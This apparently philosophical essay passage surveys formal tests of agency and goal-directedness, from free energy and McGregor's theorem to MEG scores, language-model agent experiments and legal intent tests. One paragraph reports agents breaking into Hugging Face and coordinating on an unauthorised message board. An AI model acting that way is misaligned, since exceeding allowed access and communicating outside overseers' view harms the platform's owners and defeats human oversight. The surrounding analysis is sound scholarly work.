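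*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* makes a related distinction between describing a system that already exists and engineering one by first writing down a generative model. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), which deals with engineered agents, a belief is a set of numbers that the agent adjusts to reduce free energy. The simulated animal in the T-maze is of this type. It differs from the governor in every quantity that the two descriptions share:

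| Quantity in the model | Watt governor | Program that computes expected free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the hidden state | Stays at ψ₀ by assumption | Stored, and updated after each observation |
| Reliability of observations | Another name for k/I | Stored as a table of probabilities |
| Preference | The angle that balances the load | Stored as a preferred distribution |
| Scores for possible actions | None | One for each action or plan it compares |

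An experimenter could change any entry in the last column without changing the others. If we swapped the animal's preferences for cheese and shocks, it would still go to the cue and read the arrow correctly, but would then walk into the arm with the shock. If we reversed its belief about where the cheese was, it would walk into the same arm by mistake. In the governor, we can't change the precision without changing the flywheel. No part of the machine corresponds to α, so changing it does nothing as long as it stays large.

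We can therefore observe that the program compares possible futures using stored estimates and preferences, rather than merely choosing to describe it that way. The same would be true of a brain if neuroscientists found such quantities there. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes contrasts the free energy principle, which he considers a tautology, with a specific hypothesis about how part of the brain works, which might turn out to be false. We could learn that a brain has a model only from a hypothesis of this specific kind.

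The predictions are not new to everyone, however, because the engineer who wrote the program already knew what was in it. Seth and colleagues' test works better as advice about when to accept that a system has a model than as a definition of having one. If it were a definition, whether the program had a model would depend on who was trying to predict it, which is the problem Nozick raised for Dennett with his example of the Martians.

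The remaining question is whether a system that stores and uses an estimate thereby believes something. Someone who accepts Fodor's undemanding definition of belief may have little to dispute except whether the estimate has the right content. Enactivists would require the system to have a stake in being right, and Searle would require a connection with consciousness, so their disagreement with Fodor's definition is not just about words. None of these experiments tests for either requirement.

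## Whether behaviour alone can separate agents from other systems

An experimenter can test whether a machine uses its stored estimates by altering them. Often nobody can do this, because the machine belongs to someone else or its internals are too hard to interpret, so an observer must judge it by its behaviour alone. On Dennett's view, behaviour should be enough to identify an agent. McGregor and colleagues formalised a simplified version of his intentional stance mathematically, and their results show that little follows from the fact that a system behaves as if it had a goal.

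### An imagined environment with a success signal

McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist studying a robot that someone else built for an unknown purpose. The theorist knows the robot's whole policy, which is more than any real observer knows.

The theorist then invents an environment that takes in the robot's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step, the environment also produces a signal that means either "success" or nothing. The robot never receives this signal, which the theorist uses only to define a goal. The goal is always to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once.

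If no other policy would do better in the invented environment, the robot's policy is optimal for it. Under this framework, one can then describe the robot as believing that it is in that environment and pursuing that goal, even if the environment doesn't resemble the real one. For example, a robot that keeps pushing at a locked door may be acting optimally for an environment in which the door sometimes gives way.

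Free energy theorists usually look for one privileged set of beliefs, tied to the system's actual surroundings. McGregor and colleagues consider every set of beliefs and goals that would make sense of the behaviour, and there are usually many.

### Why some goal always fits

Some descriptions fit every system. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) define a "doom" environment in which success never occurs. No policy has any chance of success there, so all policies are equally good and hence optimal. It is therefore permissible to describe a coin, a clock or a person as facing doom.

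A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the only optimal one. Anyone who knew the goal and the beliefs could then work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has a description of this kind if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it always responds to the same history in the same way.

Every deterministic system has such a description because we can imagine an environment built around its behaviour. This environment returns random sensor readings and gives a 3/4 chance of success at every step, as long as the system has always done exactly what it in fact does. If the system departs from that behaviour even once, success becomes impossible from then on.

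The chance that the system has not succeeded after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Every rival has a smaller chance of success. One that departs at the first step has only that step's chance, 0.75. One that departs at the second has 1 − (1/4)², or 0.9375, and one that departs at the tenth has about 0.999999.

The construction uses random readings so that the environment tests how the system responds to everything it could sense. The chance of success at each step has to be less than one, because a system that was certain to have succeeded already could do anything afterwards and still be optimal.

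A system that behaves randomly can't be the only optimal one. Suppose a device tosses a coin once and then says either "yes" for ever or "no" for ever. If always saying "yes" would succeed with probability 0.6 and always saying "no" with probability 0.4, the device succeeds with probability 0.5, which is worse than always saying "yes". If the two answers are equally good, the device does only as well as either. McGregor and colleagues show that any random policy is a mixture of other policies in this way, and at least one policy in a mixture does at least as well as the mixture itself.

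They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". The only feature shared by all systems whose behaviour is directed at a goal is that they are deterministic. An observer cannot use this feature to identify agents, because a clock is also deterministic and a person quite possibly is not. The contrived goal in the proof resembles the one Dennett attributed to a lectern.

### A language model with fixed and random sampling

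A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word piece, and a separate setting determines how the program picks one. If the program always picks the most probable, and the hardware adds no randomness, the whole system is deterministic. By the theorem, its behaviour is then the only optimal behaviour in some environment. In the contrived version, the model is treated as believing that it will lose its goal for ever unless it writes exactly the text it does write.

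If the program instead picks at random according to the probabilities, no environment makes its behaviour uniquely optimal, though the behaviour may still be optimal in a weaker sense. For example, if two replies are both certain to satisfy the user, a model that chooses between them at random is optimal for satisfying the user, but so is one that always gives the first reply.

The network's internals are the same in both cases. Computers usually generate random choices from a starting number called a seed, so someone who knew the seed could predict every word and would again be describing a deterministic system. It would be odd if a machine gained or lost a goal because someone learned its seed, which is a good reason not to read the theorem as a definition of agency.

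The link with determinism also depends on which rival systems we allow. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. The driver needs to leave at the second exit but has no memory, so can't tell whether any exits have gone by. Both deterministic policies fail, because always leaving means taking the first exit and never leaving means missing the second. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p is 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory, so a random system can be uniquely suited to a goal, given its limits.

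### Acting as if one had not yet succeeded

If a system has beliefs, they should change sensibly as it learns, and McGregor and colleagues prove that they can. Suppose a system's policy is optimal for some environment. After the system acts and receives a reading, the rest of its policy is optimal for a version of that environment updated by Bayes' rule. The update must account for the action, the reading and a fact the system never observed, which is that it has not yet succeeded.

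Their example shows why. I will restate it with a radio operator who wants at least one distress call to get through. The first call gets through with probability 0.9, but the operator hears nothing either way. A second call would get through only on channel A if the first got through, and only on channel B if the first failed.

The evidence favours channel A, which is the working channel nine times in ten, but B is the better choice for the second call. If A works, the first call has already got through and a second adds nothing. Choosing B makes it certain that at least one call gets through, while choosing A leaves the chance at 0.9. The best operator therefore behaves as if the first call had failed, although it probably did not.

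Another permissible description of the same operator uses an environment in which success can occur only once. Under this description, the operator updates in the ordinary way and believes, with probability 0.9, that the first call got through, but sees nothing further to gain if it did. The two descriptions predict identical behaviour but attribute different beliefs to the operator. We could ask a human operator which description is right, but we can't tell from a policy alone.

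Even this kind of consistency can fail in systems with limited memory. Tossing a coin is the best the absent-minded driver can do without memory, but we cannot interpret the driver as updating its beliefs in the way just described.

### Interpreting the inside as well

One response is to require that the beliefs correspond to something in the machine. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) starts with a machine whose internal workings are fully known. An interpretation assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states of an imagined POMDP. When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the distribution assigned to the new state must be the one Bayes' rule gives. The machine's output must also be the best action, given that distribution and the rewards in the POMDP. Biehl and Virgo propose the term "agent" for the machine together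 with such an interpretation.

They use a decision problem that Sondik published in 1978 to show that such machines exist. The machine stores one number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a hidden state is of type 1 rather than type 2. It performs one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher. If the number is 0, one kind of input changes it to 0.25 and the other to about 0.67, which are the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives in Sondik's problem.

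This approach rules out attributions that the policy alone would permit, because the machine's internal changes have to match the supposed changes of belief. It also allows the machine to be wrong about the world, since only consistency matters. But it requires exact updating, so it excludes any system that only approximates Bayes' rule, probably including every animal.

It also lets in some very simple devices. An example is the heating device that stores a 1 if the motion sensor has just fired and a 0 if not. If the imagined model treats each hour as independent, with an even chance that someone is home, then the latest reading is the only relevant evidence. We can therefore interpret the 1 as a probability of 0.89 that someone is home and the 0 as a probability of 0.18, and the device updates perfectly. With suitable rewards, heating after a 1 and not after a 0 is also optimal. So knowing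 the internal states doesn't rule out undeserved interpretations unless we also ask whether the machine does anything that a simpler account would miss.

### Agents and devices

Dennett's own answer to the lectern was to compare descriptions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" directly by how it responds to its inputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. Starting with equal odds, they use Bayes' rule to work out which kind of description better accounts for what the system did:

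P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_device is the same for the devices.

The test case is a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 such situations, so more than 10¹⁴ deterministic devices are possible. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons and takes the best route there, with occasional mistakes. The scores below are negative logarithms of the two averages, so a lower score means a better description.

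| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

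For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to one in favour of an agent. The slow route also points to an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there at all.

The results depend heavily on the list of candidates. The agent score of 30.3 for the triangle that changes direction assumes that agents may occasionally switch goals. When Orseau and colleagues allowed each agent only one goal, the score rose to 92.1 and the method classified the triangle as a device. The wall-follower might likewise look more like an agent if the list of goals included staying clear of walls. The method also has no category for things that are neither agents nor devices, so it classifies random movement as a device with probability 0.92, although neither description fits well.

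McGregor and colleagues object that this test assumes we already have separate classes of agents and non-agents, which their theorem puts in doubt. I think this would not much trouble Orseau and colleagues, who call the probability subjective and say it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. They consider a thermostat a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is a clearer case of an agent, because saying that it wants to win is far easier than listing its weights, even though it reacts to each position without searching ahead.

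### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is rather than classifying it as an agent or a device. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better we can predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves. Its supposed goal has a utility of +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

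Not every mouse with a goal pursues it perfectly, so the method uses a whole family of imaginary mice. Each gets a certain amount of cheese on average and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the model assumes nothing more about it than it has to. The imaginary mice follow the rule

π_β(action) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) / (the sum of the same expression over all actions)

When β is zero, the imaginary mouse moves at random. As β grows, it chooses the cheese more and more reliably, and when β is negative it tends to avoid the cheese. For a single decision with n possible actions, the score is

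MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln π_β(action) − ln(1/n)]

The average covers the actions that the real mouse takes. For several decisions, one adds up the terms.

Suppose the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The imaginary mouse that predicts it best also does so 80 per cent of the time, which requires β = ln 2. Its predictions have an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with ln ½, or −0.69, for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats.

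| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Never | Minus infinity | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a mouse that always runs away from the cheese the same score as one that always runs towards it. They accept this because always running away is just as unlikely to be an accident, and they point out that one could make the score negative for mice that do worse than chance.

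The score has some sensible properties. Doubling all the utilities does not change it. It is zero for a system that acts at random, and also when nothing the system does can affect the goal. Its maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a mouse that faced ten such choices could score up to 6.9 nats. This makes sense if we read the score as an amount of evidence, since a longer task gives a system more chances to show that its success is not luck.

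When the goal is unknown, one can search a class of goals for the one that scores highest. But if the class includes contrived goals about the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, as we would expect from the theorem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing goals about something else, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative.

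The drawback is that someone has to choose which possible goals to test for. A mouse that always seeks warmth and ignores cheese will score zero if the experimenter tests only for goals about cheese, so a low score does not show that a system has no goal.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) tests this measure against awkward cases and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

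In one case there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing it as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the definition therefore makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. But the formula gives a score of zero, even for a mouse that always goes left, because when no action affects the utility, every imaginary mouse moves at random whatever its β.

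Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in that situation, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, because a hungry mouse in an empty corridor can't show us that it wants cheese.

The paper also considers a stone in place of the mouse, and accepts that the measure may already handle this case. A stone can do only one thing, so we can predict its behaviour perfectly without mentioning cheese, and it scores zero.

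Next, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on how one sets up the model. If the goal concerns only whether the mouse ends up in the hole, both moves have the same utility and the score is zero again. If the goal could also concern how quickly it gets there, a mouse that always took the shorter way would score above zero. That seems right, because a mouse moving at random would not always take the shorter way.

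The case of two mice is more difficult. Each mouse chooses where to go after smelling the cheese and seeing what the other decides. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the mice move at the same moment, so each decision influences the other and the causal diagram contains a loop, which the measure does not allow. Dividing time into smaller steps would remove the loop, since a mouse can only respond to a move that has already happened. But if mouse A heads away from the cheese, mouse B still has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and A may be taking B's reasoning into account. Methods for such problems exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially.

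One can still hold A's policy fixed, treat A as part of B's surroundings and score B. This works if A's behaviour is stable, but not if A adapts to B, as we would expect when two agents compete for the same cheese.

### How finely to describe a goal

I think the most serious objection concerns how to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese. It might want to eat the cheese, to stop being hungry, or to keep other mice from getting it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that we have no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition added.

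The measure does not solve this problem, and two of MacDermott and colleagues' results make the problem clearer. They placed a simulated agent on a grid with a cliff and enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score for reaching the target fell as the target grew, because reaching it became easier and gave less evidence of a goal. But when they searched for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares explained its behaviour better than the goal they had given it.

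They also prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the outcome. For example, a mouse that wants cheese, and can get it only by being in the right square, scores at least as high for being in that square as for getting the cheese.

Experiments can help distinguish one goal from another, and goals from habits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) compares a rat that wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one with a rat that wants the big yellow cheese and a small pink one. The two goals lead to different behaviour, so an experimenter can find out which one a rat has by offering it both small cheeses. The paper also describes reward devaluation, in which the experimenter makes a familiar outcome worthless. If water has been moved and the rat soon stops running to the old location, this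 is evidence that the rat was after the water and not just following a habit.

Such tests can separate any two goals that would lead to different behaviour in some situation the experimenter can arrange. In principle, they can identify a system's goal from its behaviour, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions this requires. The system must see everything relevant, pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be free to design those environments. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

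Some differences in what a system believes or wants would not show up in any behavioural experiment. McGregor and colleagues mention someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but not that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both beliefs concern the same state of the jar, and the McGregor framework treats them as one. It would also treat wanting to meet Superman and wanting to meet Clark Kent as the same desire.

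Even so, "in the eye of the beholder" overstates the observer's role. The observer chooses the goal and the variables, but not the score that results. Similarly, the distance between two towns depends on which towns we pick, but it is not a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard do not consider the measures fundamentally misguided. They want researchers to state their assumptions and to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in multi-agent simulations.

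### Reading goal-directedness from activations

Another way to avoid naming a goal is to look for signs that a system has some goal or other. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare ways in which a policy might have arisen. One can pick a policy at random, or pick a reward at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it. One can also use a sparse reward, which is close to zero almost everywhere, so that only a policy that looks far ahead will do well. The goal-directedness of a policy is then a ratio:

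G = P(policy | the more goal-directed way) / P(policy | the less goal-directed way)

Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate G. If the two origins are equally likely beforehand and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 to the more goal-directed one, G is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

In simulated worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature for classifying a policy as goal-directed was whether it stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed did so less often and kept more states within reach.

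Xu and Rivera then trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and others on only one token, chosen at random. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. It also ranked models trained on a different set of problems in the expected order, placing those that received feedback on ten tokens between the two extremes.

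Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. The classifier clearly detects something about how a model was trained. But the idea that models with sparser feedback are more goal-directed is an assumption carried over from the small worlds, and the experiment doesn't test it. A model that gets feedback on one random piece of a solution doesn't obviously plan further ahead than one that gets feedback on all of it.

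Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, so a classifier trained on some of them may fail on others. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse can learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow.

They support this with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tried to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used activations rather than weights. Networks that do the same job can have very different weights, and sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the relevant sense.

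### Whether simplicity can exclude contrived goals

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture a central part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. They can say which descriptions are permissible but not which are better. They suspect the answer may lie in bounded rationality, the study of how to act well with limited memory or computing power.

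Comparing a system only with rivals that could run under the same limits gives a sensible description of imperfect systems. A chess program that looks three moves ahead does not play optimally, but it may be the best program that can run in the time allowed. However, restricting the rivals can make new descriptions permissible but never rules one out. In the contrived environment, a deterministic system does better than every possible rival, so it also does better than any smaller group of them. We would still need a reason to prefer the sensible description to the contrived one.

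Simplicity gives us a way to distinguish contrived goals, which are built to fit whatever a system does, from more useful ones. To state a contrived goal, we have to spell out everything the system would do in every situation, because any departure has to count as failure. That description is at least about as long as a direct account of the behaviour, so mentioning a goal doesn't make it shorter. In contrast, "It wants to win at Go" is short, and a great many moves follow from it.

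But these moves follow only if someone supplies a method for working out good moves. Orseau and colleagues point out that a device can contain a general planning program together with a goal. Suppose, for illustration, that the planning program takes 1,000 bits and the goal takes 20. A device of about 1,020 bits would behave exactly like the agent. However long we watched, the agent description could never be more than about 1,000 bits shorter than the device description.

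That is still an overwhelming lead, but it exists only because the agent description incurs no penalty for the computation its planning requires. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time as well as for length. Almost everything might then look like an agent, since devices would be penalised for their calculations and agents would not. They suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. This is reasonable, but we can't tell from the behaviour that twice is the right number, and in a close case another choice could change whether a system counts as an agent.

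In practice, the contrived goals also give no reliable prediction of what a system will do next. The theorem assumes that the theorist knows the system's whole policy, but a real observer has only a limited record of its behaviour. Countless contrived goals fit any such record, and they imply different future behaviour. Saying that the mouse "wants the cheese" gives a definite prediction of what it will do in a corridor it has never seen, and that prediction could fail. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to find precise definitions of goals and beliefs, observes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. A record of the drone's flights so far might fit both goals, and we would want to know which one it has before it arrives.

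Better predictions can give us good grounds for treating one system as an agent and another as a mere device, but only if the two behave differently, which the calculating controller and the bare wire do not.

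## What the tests say about language models and AI agents

A language model fits the mathematics of free energy well in one respect. The first stage of training adjusts the model to lower the average surprisal of the next token in a large body of text, and surprisal is the first term in the formula for variational free energy. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit 2023) concludes that language models fit active inference except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the results. An animal that moves into the shade feels cooler a moment later, whereas a chatbot in 2023 could write a cake recipe but received no information about how the cake turned out.

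Kulveit listed reasons to expect that the loop would soon close. Kulveit suggested that, as a result, models might become more aware of themselves and might acquire a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world.

### How far agents have closed the loop

The AI agents of 2026 get the feedback that Kulveit found missing. Software runs the model repeatedly, carries out the commands the model writes and adds the results to the model's next input. A coding agent can run a test, read which part failed, change the program and run the test again. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, describes cyber tests in which models had access to the open internet. How people outside the laboratory react to such a model may affect what it reads next.

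Language model agents get feedback from their actions but do not always use it well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that these agents, including leading ones, did poorly in simulated grids where they could see only part of the map, and often retraced their steps for no reason. Their memory is also limited. In most agents the network's weights stay the same throughout a run, so the results of an action change only the text the network reads. When that text grows too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from it, losing whatever the summary leaves out.

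A closed loop also doesn't show that an agent acts for the reason active inference gives. Developers train these agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a tendency to complete tasks would explain most of what they do. A model that made its surroundings more predictable when this didn't help with its task would be good evidence for the drive Kulveit described.

### Which thing is the agent?

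Anyone who tests a language model for agency first has to decide whether to test the trained network, a single run of it (such as one conversation or coding job), or the character the model plays, such as a helpful assistant.

In the hierarchy of Kagan and colleagues, a system belongs in Class III only if its own activity changes the rule by which it transforms its input. A trained network is in Class II because its weights are fixed and the same text always yields the same probabilities. A run seems to belong in Class III. If an agent notes in its plan that a certain server sends false error messages, it will treat the next message from that server differently. But one can also describe the run as a fixed rule applied to an ever longer text, which would put it in Class II. The classification depends on whether one counts the earlier text as part of the system or as part of its input. Even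 if the run is in Class III, it is only a candidate for agency, because being in that class is not enough.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) discusses the network and the character. Shevlin sets aside consciousness and the more demanding theories of what makes a state about something, and asks only whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the light sense required for everyday explanation.

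According to the first framework, which Shevlin calls "mindless machines", language models have no mental states and nobody should talk as if they did. The usual argument for this is that the model merely predicts the next word. Shevlin, like Grzankowski and colleagues, thinks this argument is too quick. It may still work for what Shevlin calls "deep" psychological concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, as opposed to "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which largely do not.

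The second framework treats the model's apparent mind as fiction. On this view, saying that the assistant wants to help is like saying that Hamlet wants revenge, which is useful for following the play but not literally true. Shevlin objects that companies now design chatbots to make people attribute minds to them in earnest, so users find it hard to keep treating those minds as fiction. In a survey Shevlin cites of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. Shevlin also points out that role-play normally needs someone to play the role. Hamlet is played by an actor with beliefs and desires, so calling the assistant a character raises the question of what is playing it.

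The comparison between a language model and a stage actor is harder to maintain when the model can use tools. An actor who stabs Polonius on stage doesn't injure the other actor, but a model with access to a file really does delete it when playing a character who deletes it.

Shevlin develops a third framework, in which language models may be minimal cognitive agents. Their belief-like and desire-like states would be a matter of degree, along several dimensions. This allows for large differences between people, language models and simpler systems. It also suggests measuring the dimensions separately, for example how long a model keeps to a goal and how readily it responds to evidence.

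By most of the tests in this literature, the best candidate for an agent is a single run of the model. A run has an assigned goal and a record of what it has done so far, and it acts on its surroundings and responds to the results. The network does nothing until software runs it, and software may run it thousands of times at once for people with opposite aims. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts each run as one agent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Some of them joined experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each run was only trying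 to pass its own test.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

A system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it isn't really trying. The measures of goal-directedness in the previous section mostly don't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

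GD = (actual result − result of acting at random) / (best result its abilities allow − result of acting at random)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and that two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average. One model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm, while another measures them badly and could reach only 16 cm. If both build 16 cm towers, the first scores 0.5 and the second scores 1, because it did as well as it could.

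To find out what a model can do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of a task separately. In the tower task, the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading contains random error. They first asked the model only for the height of one block and recorded the size of its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of which tower a model with errors of that size would build. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

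Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall somewhat short on tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

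In one run, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Two of the readings, 10.17 and 10.29 cm, differed by 0.12 cm, but a single reading of a block that size is typically off by about 1 cm. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements but would go ahead for now, then built towers that were less equal than they could have been.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that some of what we would call motivation is a property of the network, even if particular goals belong to the run. Instructions had only a moderate effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring it close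 to its full ability.

A low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks goals, because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be serving that goal efficiently. The tested models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and in recent incidents agents have shown the opposite fault, pursuing an assigned task too hard.

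### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation*, a later experiment, looked for goals that nobody had assigned. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through grids towards a target square, this time with the whole map visible. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more like mazes, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the target's location rather than to a familiar layout.

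The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the target in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, two routes to the target were equally short and one passed over a useless key. The model collected the key 67 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the key made no difference to its route. It reached the target in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same grid without a key.

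This could be a weak desire for keys or a habit learned from text about games, in which keys are usually worth having. The prompt also explained what keys were for, which may have drawn attention to them. The devaluation tests that psychologists use on rats could help distinguish desire from habit. If the model kept collecting keys after learning that they lowered its score, habit would be the better explanation.

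### Borrowing tests of intent from the law

Courts cannot look inside a defendant's head, so they infer intent from what the person did. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to do the same for AI systems, and say explicitly that by intentionality they do not mean consciousness. From case law and philosophy they take five features of behaviour, and give each a score from 0 to 4:

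- Purpose is having a stable objective.
- Foresight is anticipating what will follow from an action.
- Volition is starting actions without a prompt.
- Temporal commitment is keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- Coherence is consistency between means and ends, and between actions and explanations.

Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test averages the five scores and uses the result to place a system on one of five levels. Higher levels call for closer human oversight. Chiappetta and Mahari stress that these features depend on design. A developer can reduce a system's foresight by limiting how far ahead it plans, and reduce its commitment by shortening its memory.

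The test is still a proposal, and the paper does not apply it to a real system. Its only example is an imaginary assistant for drafting contracts, which it places at about 3.0, the bottom of the second-highest level. Because the test averages its scores, a system can qualify for less oversight just when it becomes harder to trust. A system with full marks scores 4.0 and belongs on the highest level. If it begins to act against its own stated reasons, and its coherence drops from 4 to 1, its average falls to 3.4 and it moves down to a level with less oversight.

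The result also depends on which features go on the list. Lassiter and Bent also use five dimensions to organise their survey of tests for AI agents, but they include learning and interaction with an environment, which Chiappetta and Mahari leave out, and they omit foresight.

*Operational Agency* (2026), another legal proposal, treats a system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for the guilty mind that criminal law requires. It infers the system's purpose from its objective function, the quantity that training optimises, and uses this as evidence about the state of mind of the people who built and deployed it. This makes sense for judging the developers, but it is a less reliable guide to what the system itself pursues. As the useless key shows, a model can acquire tendencies that are not part of its objective.

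### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can look for a model's beliefs and goals in its internal activity instead of inferring them from its behaviour. In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers coined the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining AI systems in terms of attitudes such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) examine a common way of doing this, in which researchers list the features that make a state a belief, find a candidate state in the network, and check whether it has those features. On one such list, beliefs should be mostly true, fit together, occur across many subjects and guide what the system does.

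The usual tool is a probe, like the one used to read the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity. Friedman and Duede warn that a probe may find the researcher's concepts instead of the model's. In the Othello studies, results differed greatly depending on whether the probe looked for black and white squares or for "mine" and "yours". A probe for truth might likewise detect what most people believe, since the two usually coincide. One early probe learned to tell true statements from false ones but failed when the statements contained a negation. Later studies of larger models found a more general pattern, and one study found two separate patterns that both track truth. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers have no consensus on whether these models have beliefs.

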